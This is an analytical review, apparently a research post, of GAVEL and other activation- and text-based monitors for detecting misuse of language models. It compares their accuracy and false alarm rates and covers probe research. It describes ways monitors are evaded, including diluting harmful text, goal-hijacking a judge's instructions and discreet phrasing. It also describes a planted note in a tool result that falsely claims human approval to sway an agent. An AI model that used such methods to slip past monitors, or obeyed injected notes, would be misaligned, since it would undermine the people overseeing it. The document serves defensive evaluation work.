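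Llama Guard 4's balanced accuracy appears to be wrong. Its average TPR is 0.79 and its average FPR is 0.03, which gives (0.79 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.88 rather than 0.93. The higher number is close to its ordinary accuracy, the share of all conversations it classified correctly, which is higher because there are five harmless test conversations for every harmful one. Correcting this would widen GAVEL's lead. Perspective's AUROC of 0.08 for anti-LGBTQ content can't be right either, because Perspective flagged 26% of the harmful conversations and almost none of the harmless ones, which implies an AUROC of at least about 0.26.

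The averages also depend heavily on what each tool was made to catch. OpenAI's tool did very well on the two hate categories, with an AUROC of 1.00 for anti-LGBTQ content and 0.99 for racism, but no better than chance on elections, delusions and the three scams. It detects violations such as hate and self-harm, and isn't meant to flag a campaign speech. GAVEL had a rule for each of the nine categories. The averages are useful to a company that wants to forbid exactly these nine things, but they don't show that OpenAI's tool is bad at catching what it was made to catch.

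### Are steering methods fair opponents?

Three of the methods in the table are designed to change what a model does. Two of them, Circuit Breakers and RepBending, retrain a model so that harmful content disrupts its normal operation or makes it refuse, and neither produces a score. To get a yes-or-no result from them, Rozenfeld and colleagues gave the retrained model a whole conversation as one string and asked it to repeat the text. They then used a second language model to classify each response as a refusal, which counted as a detection, or a repetition, which counted as a miss.

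GAVEL describes this as consistent with how the inventors of these methods tested them. It is still an odd measure of detection, because a model might sensibly agree to repeat a conversation about a scam but refuse to run the scam. RepBending nonetheless reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.92 in seven of the nine categories. Its average is low because of delusional conversations (0.57) and election propaganda (0.50), which a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may well treat as acceptable.

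CAST was easier to adapt. It normally measures how far an activation points along a concept vector, then steers the model if the value is high. The team kept the measurement and dropped the steering, but the thresholds were poorly set. On e-commerce scams, CAST had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it usually scored scams above harmless conversations, yet it flagged 96% of the harmless ones. A higher threshold would have removed many of those false alarms. The team built the vectors from pairs of malicious and neutral texts, so they may also have captured the subject of a conversation as much as the harm in it.

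Legilimens, a tenth method reported only in the paper's appendix, had a similar problem. It is a small classifier on the activations of Llama 2, trained on 9,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless dialogues. It flagged 70% of the harmless conversations on related subjects, but none of the everyday chats in a separate test. This is good evidence that detectors trained on broad misuse data can learn the topic instead of the harm, which is the complaint that motivated GAVEL.

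### The closest comparison

The comparison with the activation classifier matters most for the central claim that detecting small concepts works better than detecting whole categories of misuse. Like GAVEL, the classifier reads Mistral-7B's attention outputs token by token. The team trained it to identify the category of misuse, using 9,000 harmful dialogues, 1,000 from each category. It caught 91% of the harmful test conversations, compared with GAVEL's 94%, and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones.

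Phishing accounts for more than half of those false alarms. The classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, and without that category its average false positive rate falls from 7% to 3.5%. It also missed 38% of the election propaganda.

The false alarms probably occurred because the classifier never saw a harmless dialogue in training. It learned to tell phishing from romance scams, and could do that by subject alone. GAVEL's detector had no harmless examples either, but it learned narrower concepts, and the rules require several of them together. This supports the idea behind GAVEL. But a company that built a classifier for each category would normally include harmless examples, and adding near misses like those in this test might remove much of the difference. The training material also differed. The classifier learned from complete dialogues, while GAVEL's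 detector learned from short texts that Mistral-7B had rewritten to fit a given concept. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rules alone caused the improvement.

The paper illustrates GAVEL's better precision with a harmless conversation in which a user asks an assistant about SQL and how to speed up a slow query. The assistant explains that a certain query might return arbitrary results. All the other methods flagged the conversation, but GAVEL didn't. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that the assistant's remark sounded like an attack on the database, whereas GAVEL's rule requires the model to write faulty SQL itself.

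### GPT-4 as a judge

The team also used GPT-4 as a text monitor, giving it the definitions behind GAVEL's rules and asking it to classify the same conversations. They then repeated the comparison under three kinds of stress. The rates below are averages of the paper's TPRs for the nine categories.

| Test | What changes | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Misdirection | harmless, unrelated text dilutes the harmful content | 0.94 | 0.23 |
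| Goal hijacking | the text tries to override the judge's instructions | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Evasion | the writing is deliberately discreet | 0.95 | 0.84 |

On plain text, GPT-4 was as good as GAVEL at catching misuse. Most of its false alarms came from harmless conversations related to elections, 30% of which it flagged. Without the definitions, it flagged none of them, but its true positive rate for election propaganda fell from 0.85 to 0.66.

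Dilution made the largest difference. GPT-4 caught 12% of the diluted delusional conversations and none of the diluted tax scams, while GAVEL caught 87% of the diluted delusional conversations. The team assumes that an attacker can filter out the padding, so an attack counts as a success even if the harmful part makes up little of the text.

GAVEL's design explains much of its stability here. A detected concept stays in its record for the rest of the conversation, so harmless text can't cancel it, whereas GPT-4 had to give one verdict on the whole conversation. A text monitor that checked short passages separately and raised an alarm if any was harmful might also resist dilution, but Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't test one. Goal hijacking exploits the fact that the judge follows written instructions. Neither GAVEL's detector nor an ordinary text classifier has instructions to override. The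 two tests therefore expose weaknesses in a particular kind of text monitor, but they are poor evidence that text lacks the information needed for detection.

Longer conversations also raise GAVEL's risk of false alarms, but the team reports only TPRs for the stress tests.

GAVEL clearly lost one comparison with GPT-4, on discreet tax scams. Its TPR fell from 0.86 on the original scams to 0.71 on the discreet ones, while GPT-4 caught 91% of the discreet ones with the definitions and 100% without them. The rule for tax scams requires a threat, and a discreet scammer may only hint at consequences. GPT-4 could recognise the scam from the rest of the conversation. A rule's author has to anticipate what the misuse will look like, and this definition was too narrow for a cautious scammer. In other categories GAVEL did better on the discreet versions than on the originals, for example 1.00 against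 0.90 for e-commerce scams, so discreet misuse can still contain the concepts that a rule needs.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is also an old model to compare against. The team had access to GPT-5, which it used to check the test conversations. A newer judge might handle long, diluted text much better.

The same judge, GPT-4, did badly on a subtler kind of misuse, in which an assistant secretly promotes a medical service while giving supposedly neutral advice. GAVEL caught 182 of 250 such conversations and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 61 and wrongly flagged none. This is the more interesting result for activation monitoring because the text contained nothing meant to distract or instruct the judge. However, the test compares a detector made for this form of advertising with a general model from 2023.

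### Other languages, outside data and running cost

The concept detector was trained only on English texts. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested four randomly chosen categories in Spanish and Mandarin.

| Category | English TPR | Spanish TPR | Mandarin TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Phishing | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
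| Tax authority scam | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The false positive rate never exceeded 0.02. This result is some of the best evidence that the detector learned more than English vocabulary, since a list of English trigger words would not work on Mandarin text. However, Spanish and Mandarin are both very common online, so the result may not hold for languages that Mistral-7B handles poorly.

The team also tested GAVEL on samples from three public datasets made by other researchers. GAVEL's automatic tool wrote new rules and training texts for these samples, and the resulting detectors caught 76% of the phishing cases from PKU-SafeRLHF, 97% of the political cases from Reasoning Shield, and 91% of the ethnic and 98% of the homophobic cases from ToxiGen. These results make it less likely that GAVEL works only on conversations written by GPT-4.1. But the paper reports no FPR for them, and a detector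 that flagged every text would have scored 100%. ToxiGen is also machine-generated, so it can't substitute for text written by people.

GAVEL slowed text generation by about 0.7% in a test on a single RTX Ada 6000 graphics card. Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds to generate a token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds. The detector also needs about 150 MB of the card's memory. A commercial service that handles many conversations at once would have to measure the overhead again.

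### When training and test data have the same author

If GPT-4.1 writes threats or scams in a characteristic style, GAVEL's detector can learn that style from the training texts and still do well on the test.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested simpler detectors, which were classifiers trained on the activations of several open models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the collections used in training but fell sharply on other collections. A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from 99.5% to 29% on malicious prompts from HarmBench and 42% on those from AdvBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. On the familiar collections, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as those using activations.

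The researchers then tested what the classifiers had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt but keep its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama classifier still flagged about 79% of the harmless versions of the AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded these versions, the classifier flagged only 4%. It had evidently learned the phrasing typical of requests in these collections. Certain words also triggered false alarms. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

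GAVEL has some protection against this. Its detector is trained on short texts and tested on long conversations, so the two differ in form even though GPT-4.1 wrote both. Mistral-7B also rewrote every training text, which should blur GPT-4.1's style. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless test conversations too, so its general style can't separate them from the harmful ones. But the detector could still separate them if GPT-4.1 writes differently when asked for something harmful than when asked for something innocent. To check this with the bread test, someone could turn each fraudulent email in the phishing conversations into a genuine one with the same wording, then count how many conversations GAVEL still flags. A simple word-counting classifier would be another useful control.

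The team also set the thresholds using misuse conversations from the same batches as the test data, but an operator facing a new style of scam will have no such examples to use.

A stricter test is to train a detector on all collections of prompts but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each collection. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity tested a probe this way with 13 public collections and three open models. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower under this test than when training and test prompts came from the same collections. If GAVEL lost as much, its AUROC of 0.99 would fall to between 0.83 and 0.91. This is only a rough guide, because the earlier work concerned a different kind of detector.

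To improve the results, David and Fomin also tried appending a short instruction that asked the model to classify the user's message, then reading the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by roughly 3 to 4 points on two of the three models. Strangely, asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The gain is useful but too small to make up for a loss of 8 to 16 points.

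### Different tables, different false alarm rates

The paper gives GAVEL's false positive rate on harmless conversations in three places: the main comparison, the comparison with GPT-4, and an experiment that justified the choice of attention outputs. The three figures differ, even though they cover the same categories.

| Category | Main comparison | Comparison with GPT-4 | Attention experiment |
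|---|---|---|---|
| Racist content | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| E-commerce scam | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Election propaganda | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tax authority scam | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Small differences are normal if the team retrained the detector or moved a threshold, but the differences in the first two rows are harder to dismiss. An FPR of 0.14 means 70 false alarms in 500 harmless conversations about online shopping, whereas 0.00 means 2 at most. The racism result matters more for the argument, because Rozenfeld and colleagues use false alarms in innocent conversations about ethnic culture as their example of what is wrong with other detectors. The attention experiment's average FPR over all nine categories is about 0.03, the same as Llama Guard 4's. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

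The code and data are public, so outside teams could replicate the tests to settle which numbers are typical. None appears to have published a replication by early December 2026.

### False alarms in everyday chat

Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with scams or hate speech, so a company needs to know how often a monitor flags them. The team ran GAVEL on 1,000 such conversations, split between two public collections, UltraChat (requests to an assistant) and DialogueSum (everyday dialogues between people). GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of the DialogueSum ones. One version of the full results table has 6% and 0% instead.

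GAVEL had the highest false positive rate on UltraChat of all ten methods. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1% of the conversations and the activation classifier flagged 3%. This is the opposite of the result on the specially written harmless conversations. UltraChat is closer to a commercial assistant's everyday conversations.

The way the rules are defined may be one reason for the false alarms. Four of the nine include "create content", which people often ask an assistant to do, so an innocent email such as a password reset can satisfy the phishing rule. False alarms from separate rules also add up. If nine rules each misfired independently on 1% of conversations, together they would flag 8.6% of them (1 − 0.99⁹). An operator who loads a large set of shared rules will have to monitor the combined false alarm rate.

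How much this matters depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is abusive and GAVEL catches 95% of the abusive ones. In 100,000 conversations, 100 are abusive and 99,900 harmless.

| | FPR as on UltraChat (0.088) | FPR as on DialogueSum (0.008) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive conversations flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 8,791 | 799 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.1% | 10.6% |

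At the higher rate, a reviewer would read about 94 transcripts to find one case of abuse, compared with about nine at the lower rate. If the rules stopped the model instead of sending an alert, they would interrupt one in eleven innocent users at the higher rate.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. An operator could reach that rate by raising the thresholds, which it would have to choose using its own traffic, but the monitor would then miss more abuse. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 harmless conversations, even if the monitor raised no false alarms on them, and the team's sample from UltraChat had 500.

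## Do activations tell a monitor more than the text does?

GPT-4, reading only the plain text, caught as many of the harmful conversations in the GAVEL tests as GAVEL did. A company might still monitor activations for three reasons. Activations may contain information that the text monitor lacks, they may make monitoring cheaper, or an activation monitor may make different mistakes from a text monitor, so that running both catches more. Each reason needs its own evidence, because a probe can cost less than a text monitor without revealing anything that a careful reader of the text would miss.

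### Why the full text already determines the activations

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out a theoretical limit. Let O be everything a monitor can observe when it has to give its verdict, such as the prompt, the results of any tools and the answer so far. Let A be the model's activations, and let Y be the fact that the monitor should predict, for example whether the model is about to obey an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. If O includes the model's whole input, then

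I(Y; A | O) = 0

The expression on the left is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knew O. It is zero because a fixed model computes the same activations every time it processes the same text. Choosing tokens at random doesn't change this, since each chosen token is part of the text by the time the model computes its next activations.

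A text monitor that contained a copy of the model could run the conversation through the copy, obtain the same activations as an activation monitor and apply the same probe. It could therefore detect anything the activation monitor can.

Activations can help in practice because ordinary text monitors don't contain a copy of the monitored model. When Y concerns what that model will do, a monitor without its weights can't run it and has to predict its behaviour from the text alone. Text monitors are also limited in size and training. A large number determines its prime factors, so being given the factors adds no information, but it saves a long calculation. Similarly, a probe can use the results of a computation that a small text classifier couldn't perform. A text monitor also may not receive the whole input. If it has no access to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or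 to the start of a long conversation, O is incomplete and the activations may carry information about the missing part.

When a probe outperforms a text monitor, Gao therefore treats the result as a comparison of those two monitors, not as proof that the model has hidden knowledge.

### Did the hint change the answer?

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which the text alone does not determine the answer. They took stories from an online forum where authors describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model answered every story twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt containing a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the author is in the wrong. Both times, the model answered yes or no with a single letter, with written reasoning switched off.

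The researchers kept only the cases in which the model's answer agreed with the hint. A monitor then had to predict, from the hinted conversation, whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Since every conversation has a hint and a matching answer, the cases where the hint changed the answer differ from the rest in the model's own view of the story. The hint had changed the answer in 19% to 30% of the test cases, depending on the model.

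A second task is closer to computer security. An agent (a model that can use tools) retrieved a proposed software change and decided whether to accept it. The tool's result included a planted note with a false claim that a human had already approved the code and an instruction to accept it. For each accepted change, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected it without the note. Oldfield and colleagues ran this task only on the two smaller models, because the two larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything.

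### A monitor that starts after the conversation ends

The monitor in these experiments is more powerful than a linear probe. While a model processes a conversation, the software stores the vectors that attention will need when it looks back at earlier tokens. After the model has answered, the software appends a question ("Would the answer have changed without the hint?") and a marker that switches on a small set of extra weights. These weights are a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), a common way to train a model for a new job without altering its original weights. In the simplest form, which the team used, the adapter changes the output of a weight table W like this:

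output = W·h + m × (a·h) × b

Here h is the incoming vector, a and b are vectors that training adjusts, and m is 0 before the marker and 1 after it. The dot product a·h works like a probe's score and determines how far the output shifts in the direction b. Since m is 0 throughout the conversation, the stored vectors are those the unmodified model computed. The adapted model can then attend to any earlier token at any layer, so nobody has to guess which layer holds the useful information.

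The team first checked that such a monitor can detect a signal absent from the text. They randomly chose whether to add or subtract a fixed random vector in the residual stream of Qwen3-14B at one token, then trained monitors to report which they had done. The monitors succeeded. This doesn't contradict Gao's formula, because the researchers had altered the activations from outside, so the text no longer determined them.

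For the main experiment they needed activations that came from nearly the same conversation but not from the original run. They made three control versions:

- In the paraphrased version, another language model rewrote the story in different words, and the answer stayed the same.
- The serialized version kept every word but packed the whole exchange into a single user message, with tags to show who had written what.
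- The version with a new system prompt kept the words and the turns, and added a note at the start telling the model that it was processing a replay.

They trained a separate monitor on each version, always to predict what had happened in the original run. If monitors depend on traces that only the original run leaves, those trained on the control versions should do much worse.

### Most of the signal survives a rerun

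The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs on the forum stories.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, asked without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| New system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
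| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best result on every model, but by very little. The largest gain over the strongest control was 0.014, on Qwen3-32B, meaning the monitor ranked 14 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. On Gemma-4-12B the gain was 0.004, and its confidence interval includes zero. The advantage can look bigger at a fixed threshold. On Qwen3-32B, F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

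To simplify training, Oldfield and colleagues produced even the "original" activations by feeding the exact recorded tokens back into the model. In a check on Qwen3-14B, these gave almost the same results as live activations. This is an example of Gao's limit, since anyone who has the exact text and the weights can recover the activations. A company that had kept the same version of the model could therefore apply a new monitor to old transcripts without having saved any activations.

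The paraphrased version lost much more, between 0.067 and 0.102 against the original. A paraphrase keeps the story but changes the wording, and the models were sensitive to wording. In 13% to 17% of the test cases, the rewording changed the answer the model gave without a hint, and so changed whether the hint had made a difference. These cases were harder for every monitor. The original activations also helped most in these cases, often with a comparatively large lead over the other methods. A plausible reason is that the model was close to undecided, so a general understanding of the story was not enough to predict its answer. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to have explained the gain.

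The row for answer probabilities is a warning against crediting too much to the elaborate monitors. It uses one number from the model's final output:

score = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55% and the other answer 45%, the score is −0.2. If the split was 99% to 1%, the score is −4.6. A score near zero means that the model only just chose the hinted answer, so the hint may well have decided it. This rule needs no training, and on Qwen3-32B it matched the best control. But its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on the cases that were sensitive to paraphrasing than on the rest. On the software task with Qwen3-14B, its AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor with the original activations. With Gemma-4-12B, the rule scored 0.82 and that monitor 0.80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

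All the trained monitors in the table use activations from the monitored model, so all of them benefit from its weights. The experiment therefore measures what the exact original run adds for someone who already has a copy of the model. The small gap between the original activations and the controls doesn't show that an outside text monitor would do equally well. The team also cites recent studies in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over text-only predictors.

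The team also trained monitors on Qwen3-14B conversations without a hint to predict whether a particular hint would have changed the answer. The monitor with the original activations again did best. An activation monitor might therefore be able to estimate how easily a model would be swayed before anyone has tried to influence it, although this test covered only one model and a choice between two letters.

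A method that seems to reveal a model's internals may only be recovering the text. Some researchers train language models called activation oracles to describe activations in words. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that many of the oracles' successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle works out the words near an activation and paraphrases them. On three tasks where this couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance.

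### Probes against text monitors

In *Activation Monitoring*, Patel and Wang (2024) made an early case for using probes in deployed systems. They reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false positive rate and performance on new data. The probes also held up better against attackers, whatever their level of access. Later comparisons are more mixed, and their results depend heavily on the quality of the text monitor.

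Probes usually beat classifiers that only count words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the two on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. The best word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, and probes on four models scored between 0.88 and 0.93. On OR-Bench, a test set by other authors, the word-based classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, so the lead shrank to as little as 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

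For some behaviours, activation probes do only slightly better than a classifier based on word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that detect sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. These probes outscored the word-based classifier by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B and by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma 3 12B. Much of what the Gemma probes detected may have been a recognisable writing style.

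A language model that judges text is harder for a probe to beat. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applied a linear probe with 5,377 parameters to Google's Gemma 3 27B and tested the probe on harmful and harmless prompts from the WildGuardMix collection. The probe scored an F1 of 86.9 out of 100, compared with 86.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 83.2 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 82.0 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 76.9 for Meta's text monitor Llama Guard 3.

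This is an impressive result for so small a classifier, but the comparison favored the probe. The researchers trained it on prompts from the same collection, whereas the outside language models had no such training and received an instruction that nobody had carefully tuned. The probe had partly learned that collection's definition of harm. On ToxicChat, another public dataset, only 33% of its alarms were correct according to the dataset's labels. The team attributes this mainly to different definitions, since some sexual and violent requests labeled acceptable in ToxicChat would probably be labeled harmful in WildGuardMix.

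Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They trained four kinds of probe and a seven-billion-parameter text monitor on the same prompts and answers. They also tested Qwen3Guard, a ready-made four-billion-parameter text monitor. The probes and both text monitors judged answers written by Qwen2.5-32B, whose activations the probes used.

| Monitor | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
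|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe with a rolling window | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Text monitor trained on the same data | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The last two columns use thresholds that the team had set to give a 1% false positive rate on other data. The rolling probe and the trained text monitor caught the same share of harmful answers, but the probe flagged about 30 times as many harmless ones. In a million harmless answers, the probe would raise roughly 68,000 false alarms, compared with 2,000 for the text monitor. The AUROC values barely reflect this gap, since they differ by only 0.024.

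Both text monitors are much smaller than the model they judged, but that didn't hurt their performance. This may be because a good monitor can judge whether an answer is harmful from the answer alone, without knowing which model wrote it. By contrast, the monitor in the forum experiment had to predict what a particular model would have done, which depends on that model's weights.

The probes did better when the monitors had to judge answers while the model was still writing them. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of the harmful answers and raised an alarm on 1.7% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% but raised an alarm on 5.8% of the safe ones. It typically raised its first alarm earlier, 3% of the way through the answer compared with 14% for the probe. The text monitor that the team had trained on complete answers caught only 57.5% of the harmful answers.

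### What a probe saves

The evidence that probes save computation is much clearer than the evidence that they are more accurate. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe. The saving disappears if someone has to run the conversation through a second model just to obtain activations.

Copying the vectors also adds little overhead. When Gao copied one layer's activations from a seven-billion-parameter model, the delay was too small to measure for a single request and 0.067% for eight requests at once. These figures don't include the probe's own calculation, which is tiny for a linear probe.

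Prompted probing is one option between a bare probe and a second language model. The operator gives the model a written monitoring task and trains a probe on the resulting activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) recommend this method when an operator can spare some extra computation. They found that it makes good use of limited training data.

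A monitor that is cheap to run can still be expensive overall if people have to review its false alarms. One solution is to have a probe check every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a text monitor. If the probe forwards 10% of the traffic, the text monitor costs about 90% less to run. The accuracy of the combined system depends on how the two monitors' mistakes overlap.

### Combining two monitors

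Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. A company can act when either monitor raises an alarm, or only when both do. The second rule also applies when a probe filters traffic for a text monitor. The table compares two extreme cases using these invented rates.

| Rule | Errors independent: TPR / FPR | Errors identical: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
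| Act if either monitor flags | 99% / 3.96% | 90% / 2% |
| Act only if both flag | 81% / 0.04% | 90% / 2% |

A second monitor adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. If their errors are independent, the "either" rule catches most of what one monitor misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. The "both" rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses every harmful conversation that either monitor fails to flag. A probe used as a filter therefore needs a low threshold, because the text monitor never receives the conversations that the probe doesn't flag.

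Patel and Wang found that the errors of their probes were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, and argued on this basis for using both. How much this matters follows from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for two models judging the same claims. If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, and their misses have the correlation ρ, then

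share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one monitor misses 10% of harmful cases and the other misses 5%. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 0.5% of harmful cases get past both. If the second monitor misses only cases that the first also misses, 5% get past both, ten times as many. With a correlation of 0.28, 2.3% get past both.

That correlation comes from the team's own experiments, which used 15 open models to judge whether claims were true, once from the models' written answers and once from linear probes on their activations. Between pairs of models, the probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.28, against 0.25 for errors in the written answers. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims with written answers and 9.1% with probes. The rate was lower with probes only because they were more accurate.

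This is a reason not to assume that monitors fail independently just because they use activations. It doesn't refute Patel and Wang, because Gorbett and colleagues compared two different models and never paired a probe with a text classifier on the same model. Gorbett and colleagues also cite earlier findings that errors in models' written answers become more correlated as the models become more capable. A result from 2024 may therefore overstate what a company would gain by pairing a probe with a text monitor today.

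The direct test is to compare a monitor that uses both activations and text with monitors that use only one of them. Gao did this for several tasks, three of which appear below. The numbers are the shares of positive cases each monitor caught. The thresholds were meant to keep false alarms under 5%, and they did so in the test data.

| What the monitor predicts | Text side | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
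| Whether an input concerns a high-stakes situation | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 5% | 5% | 3% |

The combined monitor clearly beat both the activation monitor and the text monitor only on high-stakes inputs. The text monitor in that test was a simple word-based classifier, so the gain might have been smaller with a better one. When the limit on false alarms was loosened to 10%, the gain over the text monitor fell from 26 to about 8 percentage points, and its confidence interval included zero.

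On refusals, the text monitor was strengthened by forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. The activation monitor still caught more, which fits the idea that activations help when a monitor has to predict how a particular model will behave. Adding the text to the activations did not improve results further. All three monitors failed on injected instructions, each catching one or two of 38 cases.

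Whether activations tell a monitor more than text also depends on when the monitor has to decide. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that before an agent had written out its plan, activations predicted its unauthorized actions slightly better than text did. After that, text did as well or better. The paper also found that adding activations to text didn't improve predictions of whether the agent would report its actions falsely.

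## One rule set for different model architectures

Rozenfeld and colleagues call GAVEL's rules and excitation datasets model-agnostic because any language model can process plain text. The trained detector works with only one model, so an operator who wants to use the phishing rule with a second model has to train another detector.

### Why a trained detector can't be moved

A detector built for one model may not fit another because their activations can differ in size. GAVEL's detector for Mistral-7B takes 57,344 numbers per token, but 14 layers of Qwen3-4B, at 2,560 numbers each, would supply only 35,840. Models also differ in depth, and the six in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) have between 32 and 48 layers. Layer 26 is about four fifths of the way up a 32-layer model but just over halfway up a 48-layer one.

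Models can use the numbers in their activation vectors for different purposes even when the vectors are the same size. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, but they learned separately from random starting weights, and nothing made them use the 500th number for the same purpose. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes that detect harmful responses in models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families. Each probe had an AUROC of about 0.97 or more on data like its training data, but the cosine similarity between any two probes' weights, which can range from −1 to 1, was within 0.02 of zero. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity about 0.016 away from zero, so one model's probe weights fit another model no better than random weights would. The models may still represent harm in the same way, because two identical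 models would give the same result if the numbers in one model's vectors were shuffled.

Models also split text into different tokens. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a post by a researcher new to the field, reports that the 256,000 tokens of Gemma 2 2B and the 151,936 tokens of Qwen2.5 1.5B have only 83,499 strings in common. GAVEL's detector processes text in segments of five tokens, so a segment may cover more words on one model than on another.

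Some models lack the attention outputs that GAVEL uses. A pure state-space model has no attention step and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token. Hybrid models use attention in some layers and another mechanism in the rest. An engineer could monitor the residual stream of such a model, as Alpman and Altun did with the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. The rules would stay the same, but GAVEL's results with attention outputs would be little help in predicting how well the new detector would work.

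### What GAVEL shares

The table separates the parts of GAVEL that an operator can copy from those that belong to one model.

| Part of GAVEL | Can be copied? | Work for the owner of another model |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions of cognitive elements | yes | adopt or edit them |
| Excitation texts | yes | run them through the model |
| Rules | yes | check how often each one fires |
| Test conversations | yes | run them through the model |
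| Recorded activations | no | record them again |
| Choice of layers and type of activation | no | compare the options again |
| Concept classifier | no | train a new one |
| Thresholds | no | set them from the new classifier's scores |

A rule's action may also need rebuilding for a different model. "Alert" and "stop" work with any model, but an action that steers a model needs a vector made from that model's activations.

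The computing involved is modest for a small model. Generating 50 tokens for each of the 6,900 excitation texts would take about three hours on one graphics card, even when processing one text at a time, if the model takes 31.8 milliseconds per token as Mistral-7B did in the speed test. The recorded activations would fill about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

However, the same text can affect two models differently. If GAVEL prompts a model with strict safety training to rewrite hate speech, the model may refuse and apologise, and GAVEL would then record the apology under the label "spreading hate speech". An operator should therefore read a sample of the rewrites before training the classifier.

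### Results on four models

Rozenfeld and colleagues applied the same excitation datasets and rules to Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, and report that GAVEL protected all four against the same kinds of misuse. This is direct evidence that the datasets and rules can be reused across models. The paper gives less evidence about error rates, because it compares the models in a chart of weighted accuracy for each category, while its detailed tables of true and false positive rates cover Mistral-7B. Accuracy combines missed scams and false alarms in one number, so an operator of Qwen3-8B can't tell from it how many innocent users the rules would wrongly flag.

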